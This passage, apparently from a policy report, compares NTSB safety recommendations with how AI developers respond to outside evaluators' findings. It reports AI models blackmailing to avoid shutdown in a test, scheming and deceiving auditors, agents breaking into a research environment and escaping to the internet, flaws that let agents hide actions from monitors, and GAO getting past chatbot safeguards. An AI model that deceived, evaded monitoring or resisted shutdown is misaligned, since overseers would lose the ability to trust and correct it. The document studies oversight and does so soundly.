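An answer may also commit the recipient to very little. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the board issued 50 recommendations, some of which concerned congestion at the airport. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reported that the FAA was considering whether to change the hourly limit on arrivals but would not decide until after an analysis in 2027. Six months after the recommendations, the board's chair said the country was no closer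 to fixing many of the gaps behind the crash, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). The duty to reply produced a date that Congress and the victims' families can hold the FAA to, but it didn't produce a decision.

The board's public records may add pressure. By law, the board must put every recommendation and every official reply in a free online database, and it tracks each case until closing it. Roggow counted a median of seven letters and other exchanges per recommendation, and as many as 22. The board reiterated one recommendation seven times before closing the case in August 2024, after the FAA issued a rule requiring charter and other on-demand operators to have formal systems for managing safety. The repetition may have overcome resistance, or the FAA may have needed that long to write the rule.

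These figures don't show how much the regulator's power, the duty to reply and the public record each contribute to acceptance, because aviation recommendations usually come with all three. A better test would compare acceptance rates between recipients that have a duty to reply and those that don't, adjusting for the cost of each change.

### Companies that changed without an order

Some companies follow the board's advice directly. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controls the aircraft's pitch. The manufacturer, De Havilland Aircraft of Canada, revised its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. It also warned operators about unapproved seals that could make the mechanism harder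 to assemble. The board closed its three recommendations in April 2026. The evidence that the recommendations led to these changes is fairly strong, since each change matches a specific recommendation.

Other companies and transit agencies act before the NTSB has made a formal recommendation. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) describes a derailment in Massachusetts that investigators could not fully explain because the streetcar had no cameras recording the driver. The investigators stressed the benefits of cameras to the transit authority, which began installing them on all its streetcars. After a train overran its stop near Philadelphia, the rail operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit on the approach to end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour.

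The same report lists a case in which the board's influence is harder to judge. Two gas explosions destroyed homes in Jackson, Mississippi, in January 2024. The gas company then found 2,206 underground leaks in the city and reported that it had repaired them all. The work was presumably expensive, but two explosions in four days would give any gas company strong reasons to look for leaks, even without a federal investigation.

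An accident shows a company that a fault is real, which increases the benefit it expects from a repair, and it makes lawsuits and new rules more likely. An inspector who reports a fault in an AI system before anything has gone wrong puts much less of this pressure on the developer.

### Refusals and delays

Featherston and colleagues found that the National Transportation Safety Board had closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA since 2000 after judging the FAA's response unacceptable, or had replaced them after a later crash. Another 187 were still open, and the board was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of them. Fifteen had been open for more than ten years.

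Cost is a common objection. The journalists read the correspondence on the FAA responses that the board had rated unacceptable and found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that the agency must weigh the cost of a new rule against its benefits, while the board doesn't have to. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the board deliberately ignores costs when it makes recommendations. This makes its acceptance rate more impressive, but it also means that some refusals may be correct.

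After a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2016 that the FAA require flight data recorders and data monitoring on charter and other on-demand flights. The board has repeated the recommendation five times, and the FAA has still not satisfied it. At least 19 people have died in later accidents that led the board to raise the issue again, including the 2020 helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant. It is unclear how many of them the rule would have saved. A recorder doesn't prevent a crash by itself, but regular monitoring of its data might reveal dangerous habits beforehand.

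The FAA sometimes accepts a recommendation only for the flights where the benefit is greatest. In 2006, an airliner in Kentucky tried to take off from the wrong runway and crashed, killing 49 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then recommended cockpit warnings for all types of commercial aircraft. The FAA acted for airlines but did not extend the requirement to other flights for hire, and the board closed the recommendation as unresolved.

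Cost doesn't explain every refusal. In 2016 the board asked the FAA and three private contractors that run air traffic control services to teach controllers about recent midair collisions and to brief staff on the errors behind them. The contractors did so to the board's satisfaction, but the FAA, the regulator, did not, even though adding examples to a training course is cheap. This is only one case, but it shows that an inspector's advice can work on private companies as well as public officials.

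### What AI inspection has in common with these cases

Frontier AI inspection has some of the board's strengths, but it lacks most of the official machinery around the board.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | NTSB | US frontier AI inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | None required | Yes, under a legal mandate | Yes, with the developer's consent |
| Who could penalize the company | The trade association, by expelling it | Regulators such as the FAA | Courts and some states, but no federal agency can block a release |
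| Duty to reply | Annual self-assessment to the association | Transportation Secretary and Coast Guard | None |
| Public data | Emissions of members and non-members | Each recommendation and official reply | Scattered system cards and inspectors' reports |

Both the board and AI evaluators depend on the companies they investigate for technical help. The board lets manufacturers and operators assign experts to an investigation because those experts may know things nobody else does. But it can remove a company that breaks the rules, and it bases its conclusions on its own staff's analysis. METR had less control in the Hugging Face inquiry, where it took part only for as long as OpenAI invited it to.

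An AI evaluator usually reports a fault to the developer responsible for it. In Roggow's sample, the board addressed the party responsible for the fault in only about one case in eight. The 82% acceptance rate for the board's recommendations is therefore a poor guide to how many findings AI developers would accept. The board is more comparable to an AI evaluator that sends its findings to an agency able to block releases. Requiring developers to reply would also go further than the transport statute, which requires answers from a government department.

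AI models are also replaced faster than aircraft. Four years is a long time even in aviation, where a design may stay in service for decades. A frontier developer may have replaced a model several times by then, leaving nobody with a reason to fix the original fault. The ban on dangerous harnesses, issued within three days, shows that an agency can move much faster when it treats a finding as urgent. An AI version of the board would need to routinely work that fast, or make recommendations about a developer's testing and security practices, which last longer than any one model.

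The public data may be the hardest feature to reproduce. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other companies only because US law made both report their emissions in the same form. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no common measure of harm like pounds of toxic emissions, so a voluntary AI code could fail as Responsible Care did and no one could show it.

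## How often AI developers have publicly answered adverse findings

Researchers have no common measure of the harm that AI systems do, but they can count how often developers publicly credit an outsider when fixing a fault. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published such a count in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, released on 18 November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard. They found an adequate public response to 25 of 179 serious findings, or 14%. Developers probably fixed a larger share of the faults, but nobody outside the companies knows how much larger.

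### From 1,120 findings to 179

The count draws on 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The team identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, then narrowed them down in steps.

| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
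| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings with an adequate public response | 25 | 14% |

A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on empirical results and described a possible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. In these documents, developers set out the dangers they will guard against and the precautions they will take. A developer can't easily dismiss such a finding as trivial, because the standard comes from the industry. The team also fixed its significant-risk criteria in advance, so it couldn't adjust them later to make developers look worse.

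This choice of standard probably leaves out some ordinary harms, since the frameworks mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what large companies say publicly about AI risks, found that 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Developers might also be more willing to fix faults they discuss openly, in which case the 14% would be too low for findings about discrimination. This is only a possibility, because acknowledging a risk is much easier than fixing a fault.

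A developer's action counted as a response only if it was a specific change, proportionate to the risk, that the developer documented publicly and explicitly credited to the finding. Promises to do better and repairs that only the inspector reported did not count. Published rebuttals, even convincing ones, did not count either, because a rebuttal changes nothing in the model.

For each of the remaining 154 findings (86%), the developer may have ignored the finding, made a fix that was too small, fixed the fault without saying so, or explained why it disagreed. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent, attributable and verifiable responses, not that developers ignored 86% of the findings.

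Deciding whether a fix is proportionate takes judgment, and another team might have judged differently. Casper also had views on the subject before the study. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, he did a research residency at the UK's AI Security Institute, which works in the field the study covers. He also co-wrote a paper with Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that limited access and little time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. The Belfer study's closing recommendation of formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up fits those views. But its main result is hardly flattering to evaluators, and a second team could check the coding by classifying the same findings independently.

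The study's abstract gives combined totals for all developers. These don't show whether one company answers more often than another, or whether government institutes get more answers than academics. They also can't be used to test the prediction that developers respond less as fixes become more expensive.

### Four replies to a government test

A report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how hard it can be to classify a company's reply. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) became public on the same day as the Belfer study, too late to be included in the count. GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. In less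 than 12 hours, each chatbot supplied information that could help someone plan an attack.

GAO's report included letters from the companies. Google wrote that it was committed to building AI safely, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Anthropic described protections it had added after the tests. OpenAI reported that it had rerun the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

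In these press accounts, no company says that it made a particular change because of GAO's findings. The replies would probably all count as non-responses under the Belfer definition, although the chatbots may well have become safer. If the companies first saw the results when GAO asked for their comments, any improvements they had already made were not responses to those results.

OpenAI's retest is useful evidence about the fault, but GAO didn't verify the results. The retest also repeated old requests, and a determined user would try new ones.

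GAO made it harder for developers to respond specifically by leaving its prompts and methods out of the published report and not saying which chatbot had produced which result. It had good reason to withhold the prompts and methods, since others could copy them. Anthropic's letter asked for any further detail that would let the company reproduce the results and possibly strengthen its safeguards. An inspector who wants a particular fault fixed has to give the developer enough information to find it, even if that information is never made public.

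The companies also disputed parts of the report. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) says GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results couldn't be used to compare chatbots. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, which GAO hadn't set out to measure. OpenAI asked which details in the plans came from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. GAO cited its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided usable information. GAO published the companies' replies along with its own answers, so readers can weigh these objections, which a count of fixes would leave out.

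### How much higher the true rate could be

The effect of unannounced fixes is easy to calculate:

response rate = (25 + silent fixes) ÷ (179 − findings that required no fix yet)

A silent fix is a change that a developer made because of a finding without publicly crediting it. The denominator excludes findings that were mistaken, needed no change or were too recent to judge. The table shows the fraction under different assumptions about the 154 findings without an adequate public response.

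| Assumption about the 154 findings | Calculation | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| No silent fixes | 25 ÷ 179 | 14% |
| Developers silently fixed a quarter (38) | 63 ÷ 179 | 35% |
| Developers silently fixed half (77) | 102 ÷ 179 | 57% |
| Half required no fix yet, with no silent fixes | 25 ÷ 102 | 25% |
| Half required no fix yet, and developers silently fixed 38 of the rest | 63 ÷ 102 | 62% |

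Silent fixes could raise the response rate far more than excluding invalid or recent findings would. Excluding half of the 154 findings that developers did not publicly answer would raise the rate only to 25%. Developers would have responded to most of the 179 findings only if they had silently fixed at least 65 of those 154, or 42%.

It's plausible that developers fixed many of the problems outside testers found. System cards, where a developer would normally credit an outside tester, often mention testers only in general terms, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". xAI, then the company behind Grok, told the institute later that year that it had commissioned outside tests, but didn't name the testers.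 If a company doesn't say who tested its model, readers can't trace a later change to a tester's finding.

Most of the testing that developers report is their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classified 68% as internal. When a developer's staff and an outsider find the same fault, the developer can truthfully credit its staff.

Developers have other reasons not to credit outsiders. A developer that credits them publicly admits that the fault existed, gives evidence to anyone who later sues, and prompts people to ask why its own staff missed the problem. The incentive to stay silent is probably strongest for easy repairs. A developer that blocks a phrasing for its own benefit gains little from announcing it, so the count is likely to miss many of the fixes that inspectors can most easily bring about.

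On the other hand, a developer may credit an outside tester for a change it was already planning, because thanking testers is an easy way to look responsive. The 25 responses are therefore probably close to a minimum for the number of changes that findings caused, but the true number could be lower.

Some faults also have no complete fix. In a 2026 statement about its Fable 5 model, Anthropic said it suspected that no model could yet resist every attempt to get around its safeguards. If that's right, a developer can block one method and leave others open, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the fault was fixed. It is therefore hard to believe that developers silently fix a very high share of the faults found in safeguards.

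Inspectors who report faults privately have documented some fixes that a search of company statements would miss, so the true rate is very likely above 14%. The 57% in the table only illustrates what the rate would be if developers had silently fixed half of the remaining findings, and there is no evidence that they fixed that many.

### Findings that may not have needed a fix

An adverse finding can be wrong or exaggerated. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly acts against its developer's wishes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute's complaint that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's own researchers had a model discover that a fictional user planned to shut it down and was having an affair. They ruled out its other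 options one by one until it resorted to blackmail.

Aengus Lynch, that test's lead author, defended it as a way to show people what the risks look like. An extreme test can reveal a real weakness, but it doesn't show how often the weakness would matter in use. A developer might reasonably study such a result for months before changing anything.

Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Tests of systems made up of several agents have more sources of variation than tests of a single model. Developers know this and have their own ideas about what makes a test valid. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations and observes that many earlier ones treated models only as chatbots. The advice may be sound, but a company that helps define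 a valid test can also use that definition to dismiss results it dislikes. If the company published its reasons whenever it dismissed a result, outsiders could judge whether the objection was fair.

Other findings may have been too recent for developers to have answered. If developers had the same 90 days to reply as the US Transportation Secretary, only findings published after about 20 August 2026 would still have been within the deadline when the Belfer study appeared, although the team must have stopped looking for responses some time before then. Changing a model can take longer than writing a letter, so a longer deadline would be fair for difficult faults. Even so, recent findings can't explain most of the gap unless a very large share of all the findings date from the study's last few months.

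Some developers may never have received the finding. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers don't report the flaws they find because they lack legal protection and a reliable way to pass findings on. Others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Even when a finding is published, the right team at a developer may not have read it.

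Evaluators who work directly with a developer avoid this problem. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of recent OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, while METR's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had no company involvement. If developers responded much more often to findings from partnerships, part of the reason might be that the findings reached them more reliably, though a company that invites testers in may also be more willing to listen.

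### Findings that no one published

The study counts only published findings, and including unpublished ones could raise or lower the rate. In October 2024 about 40 researchers tested several AI systems at an exercise that NIST, the US standards agency, ran with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report, reportedly for political reasons (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies could have fixed some of the faults, but a search of published reports would find neither the faults nor any repairs.

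Developers can sometimes use exit clauses, discussed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), to block publication of an assessor's report and disclose only that a review took place. If they used these clauses mainly for findings they didn't intend to fix, the response rate for published findings would overstate how often developers respond to findings overall. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, although the report doesn't mark every place where METR removed supporting context.

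### What governments did with the findings

The Belfer Center study also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the 14% for company responses, which covers the 179 findings that met the significant-risk criteria.

A non-binding response to a finding can still put pressure on developers by making a law more likely. After the GAO report, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, promised an early hearing on AI risks and called for legislation.

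The abstract doesn't name the binding case. One candidate is the US government's order of 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about it. The Commerce Department then issued the order three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic couldn't check every user's citizenship in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

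The case falls within the study's dates but perhaps not its sample, because Amazon is neither a government institute nor an academic or evaluation organisation. It is also Anthropic's largest investor. Details of the link between the finding and the order are also disputed. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics, and that the demonstration it had seen of the method exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that before the order, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused.

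If Sacks is right, Anthropic didn't act on the finding alone but did act within hours of the order. Anthropic's account, if correct, means the government forced a burdensome change over a fault that didn't justify it. Either way, the case shows what a government can impose through a binding order, but it is little evidence of how developers treat findings without one.

### Records that would settle the question

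A public register like the National Transportation Safety Board's could replace much of this guesswork. Each entry would record the finding, the model version, the date the developer received the report, the developer's reply, any change it made, and the result of an independent retest. Sensitive details could stay confidential until the fault was fixed.

Parts of an AI version exist as proposals. Longpre and Appel have drafted a standard flaw report and want a coordination centre to send each report to every affected company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes assessors' reports that include public recommendations and the developer's responses. *Unmitigated?* proposes that companies state which AI risks they face and which safeguards address each one. This would make it easier to match a new safeguard to an earlier finding.

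A voluntary register would have the same weakness as the Belfer count if developers filled in only the entries that made them look good. Requiring developers to reply would largely solve this, because the register would also record any failure to reply.

Researchers could get a rough answer sooner by drawing 50 of the 154 findings at random and asking the developers, in confidence, for dated records of what they did about each one. If half of the 50 had led to fixes, the estimate for all 179 findings would be 57%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Retests on archived models could confirm that the faults were gone, but only the internal records could show whether a finding had prompted the repair. Developers would have to agree to share those records, and those with the most fixes they had not announced would have the most reason to agree.

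## Findings given to the developer privately

Developers seldom publish findings they receive privately, but in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults that government testers had privately reported to them, and the repairs that followed. These accounts are the best public evidence that a finding can change a product without publicity or a threat of punishment. They describe repairs and redesigns, but neither mentions postponing a release.

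### From early access to the system card

Most private findings come from the rounds of testing and repair before a release, and the public may learn of them only from a paragraph in the system card. When the US government signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST announced that government testers would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

Some inspectors also publish their own longer reports. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes cases in which GPT-5 gave auditors false measurements or broke explicit promises, though GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

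A private report can give engineers the details they need without revealing those details to attackers, but it also removes most of the outside pressure on the developer. Under the decision rule, private reports should therefore lead to many cheap repairs and few expensive ones.

### Repairs after government tests in 2025

OpenAI's clearest example concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US testing body, had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but they later built an attack that succeeded about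 half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

The evidence that CAISI's findings led to the fix is unusually strong. OpenAI named CAISI and the fault it found, and made the repair too quickly for an unrelated update to be a likely explanation. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also describes the improvements as a result of CAISI's work. But neither OpenAI nor NIST reports that CAISI retested the system, so the evidence that the fix worked comes from OpenAI.

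The UK institute's work with OpenAI did include retests. From May to August 2025, its staff tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They had access to unfinished safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week. Whenever the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again.

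The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. According to OpenAI, some led to product changes, some to better enforcement against users who break its rules, and some to further training of the filters that detect dangerous requests. The post doesn't say that every report led to a fix, but it gives the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and developing those techniques set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

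This is close to the stronger kind of evidence described earlier, in which the original inspector tests the system before and after the change. It is weaker because the institute's verdict appears in the developer's post. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the voluntary arrangement and the deep access, but the details come from the companies.

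Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly reports that both institutes tested several versions of the filters that protect its Claude models, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. After one especially serious finding, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than just block the reported method. This answers the worry that developers will fix only the exact example an inspector gives them. Anthropic was still working on a fix for a more recent finding when it published.

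Both companies chose which cases to describe, and neither says how many government findings it rejected. Their accounts therefore show that private reporting can work but not how often it does. They also can't be compared directly with the Belfer Center's result that 86% of serious published findings had no adequate public response.

Time and access probably explain much of the success. The UK testers worked with OpenAI for about three months, while SecureBio had four business days with Astra. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the government teams at critical times. It also showed them how its filters scored each attempt, so they could see which ones came closest to getting through. An inspector who has only a few days with a finished model can report a fault but will rarely be there to check the fix.

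Independent researchers can report faults privately too. OpenAI runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security company, got into an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code. They reported their method, and OpenAI reviewed its security and fixed the flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was prepared to pay four times as much for critical findings, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, so it presumably finds the reports useful. But these are ordinary security flaws, which hurt the company itself and usually have a definite fix.

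OpenAI has also published its reasons for rejecting some advice. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with it. After several weeks, they recommended changes to the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it had not adopted the others. OpenAI did voluntarily what a duty to reply would require. But the advice concerned a test method, and refusing it was less embarrassing than refusing to fix a dangerous model would have been.

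### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a copy of the model saved partway through its development), either to the public or inside the company. Anthropic had let Apollo test the snapshot, and Apollo based its advice on how often the snapshot schemed and deceived in certain tests. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card in May 2025, when it released a later version.

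Anthropic didn't release the version of the model that Apollo objected to, but this is weak evidence that Apollo influenced the decision, because developers routinely save many snapshots and release only the last. Anthropic wrote that Apollo's results largely matched its own observations. It blamed most of the behaviour on the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a known problem that Anthropic had not yet corrected when Apollo ran its tests. If that explanation is right, Anthropic would probably have corrected the problem without Apollo.

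Apollo's warning may still have made the correction more urgent, or helped staff who wanted a more thorough one. According to the system card, Anthropic partly repeated Apollo's tests on the final model before concluding that it behaved about as well as other released models. So even if Apollo's work didn't prompt the correction, it gave Anthropic a way to check it. A retest of the final model by Apollo would have been better evidence that the fault was gone.

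Deception is also harder to repair than a security flaw, because no one can point to the faulty line of code. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo present tests for hidden misbehaviour and an early training method that reduced it, though some serious failures remained. A developer may therefore make a real effort to fix deception that an inspector reports and still not eliminate it.

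### Inside and outside findings in 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough comparison between findings by outsiders and problems that OpenAI found itself. The dates rule out some explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| By 22 July | OpenAI announces stricter controls on its research systems | OpenAI and Hugging Face, after the July break-in |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | OpenAI, after the break-in and its own tests |
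| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish findings on the break-in | METR and Redwood |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | – |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | OpenAI, after a model reached the internet |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests |
| 28 September | The press reports the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra | UK institute |
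| 22 October | METR and Redwood publish a summary of flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI says it has patched | METR and Redwood |

OpenAI began responding to the Hugging Face break-in well before the outside investigators published anything. The Tribune's *OpenAI, Hugging Face tighten safeguards after AI model exploits vulnerabilities* reports that by 22 July the company was tightening its infrastructure controls and strengthening protections around training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes further measures on 18 August, including AI systems that search the company's own network for routes an attacker could use. On the same day, OpenAI announced a two-week pause it had placed on training its latest models for deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*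 (2026).

The outside reports came eight days later, so their publication can't have caused the pause. A private conversation could still have influenced it, because the investigators had worked at OpenAI's offices before publishing. The break-in itself is a simpler explanation. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, so OpenAI was dealing with a victim as well as its own evidence.

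The outside investigation mainly changed what other people knew. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, dated 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Tomek Korbak, then OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. Within three weeks of the report, Altman promised outside evaluators more access, though he was also matching Anthropic's pledge.

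A second outside project produced a clearer response. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every flaw that affected safeguards in use, and said the findings had helped it strengthen the system. The researchers hadn't verified the patches. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the exercise, so it might have found some of the flaws anyway.

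The largest changes in September followed OpenAI's own discoveries. After a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, the company paused training of its most capable models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. The company also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

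The UK institute's results on GPT-6 Astra, the version before it, became public 25 days after the release began. The institute had tested a pre-release copy with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 6.3%. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported these figures.

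Since the institute worked on a pre-release copy, OpenAI may have known the results before 3 September. It had already decided to limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. That restriction might reflect the institute's tests, OpenAI's own tests or both. The publication can't have affected the decision to begin the release, and customers who adopted Astra in its first three weeks didn't have these results.

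In all these cases, the burdensome changes followed incidents or tests inside OpenAI, and the outside findings led at most to repairs and promises of access. This fits the prediction that findings have less effect when responding to them is more burdensome. But OpenAI's own staff saw the worst events first, and an actual escape is more alarming than misbehavior in a simulation. OpenAI might have paused just as quickly if METR had discovered an escape first, and a few decisions by one company can't settle whether the prediction is right.

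### Who may publish, and what they may leave out

A developer that ignores a private finding avoids outside pressure only while the finding stays private, and how long that lasts depends on the terms of the work. In contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, testers need the company's written approval before they publish, and anything they learn from an unreleased model counts as confidential. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version. It also ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

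OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved critical ones. But the right to approve reports is broader than those purposes require. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. A legal team can check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a safety finding needs the communications team's approval, since that team's job is to manage the company's reputation.

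In the monitoring project, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. According to CNA, they expected more openness in future work.

Anthropic gave METR better terms in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication, but a person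 familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator these rights. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards.

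| Work | Access | Approval to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Released and less restricted versions, with the model's reasoning | Required | Part of OpenAI's review |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring project at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary only | Evaluators could not disclose them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Required | Part of Anthropic's approval |
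| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk staff | Not required | Narrow, and METR can challenge them in public |

Publishing a conclusion without its evidence is better than publishing nothing, but readers then have to trust the inspector. When an evaluator sees a company's secrets and tells the public only what they imply, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood calls it "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as an insult. For one of its reviews of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that the public version left out and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each conclusion that relies on such material, so that a customer or judge can at least see which ones depend on METR's word.

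Better terms for inspectors don't increase their number. *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because reading its internal documents would take up most of their time. He compares them with the large resident teams that examine big banks. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the same arrangement as exactly the oversight people had asked for. Both can be right, since six people with good access will find things that outsiders can't but will still miss a great deal.

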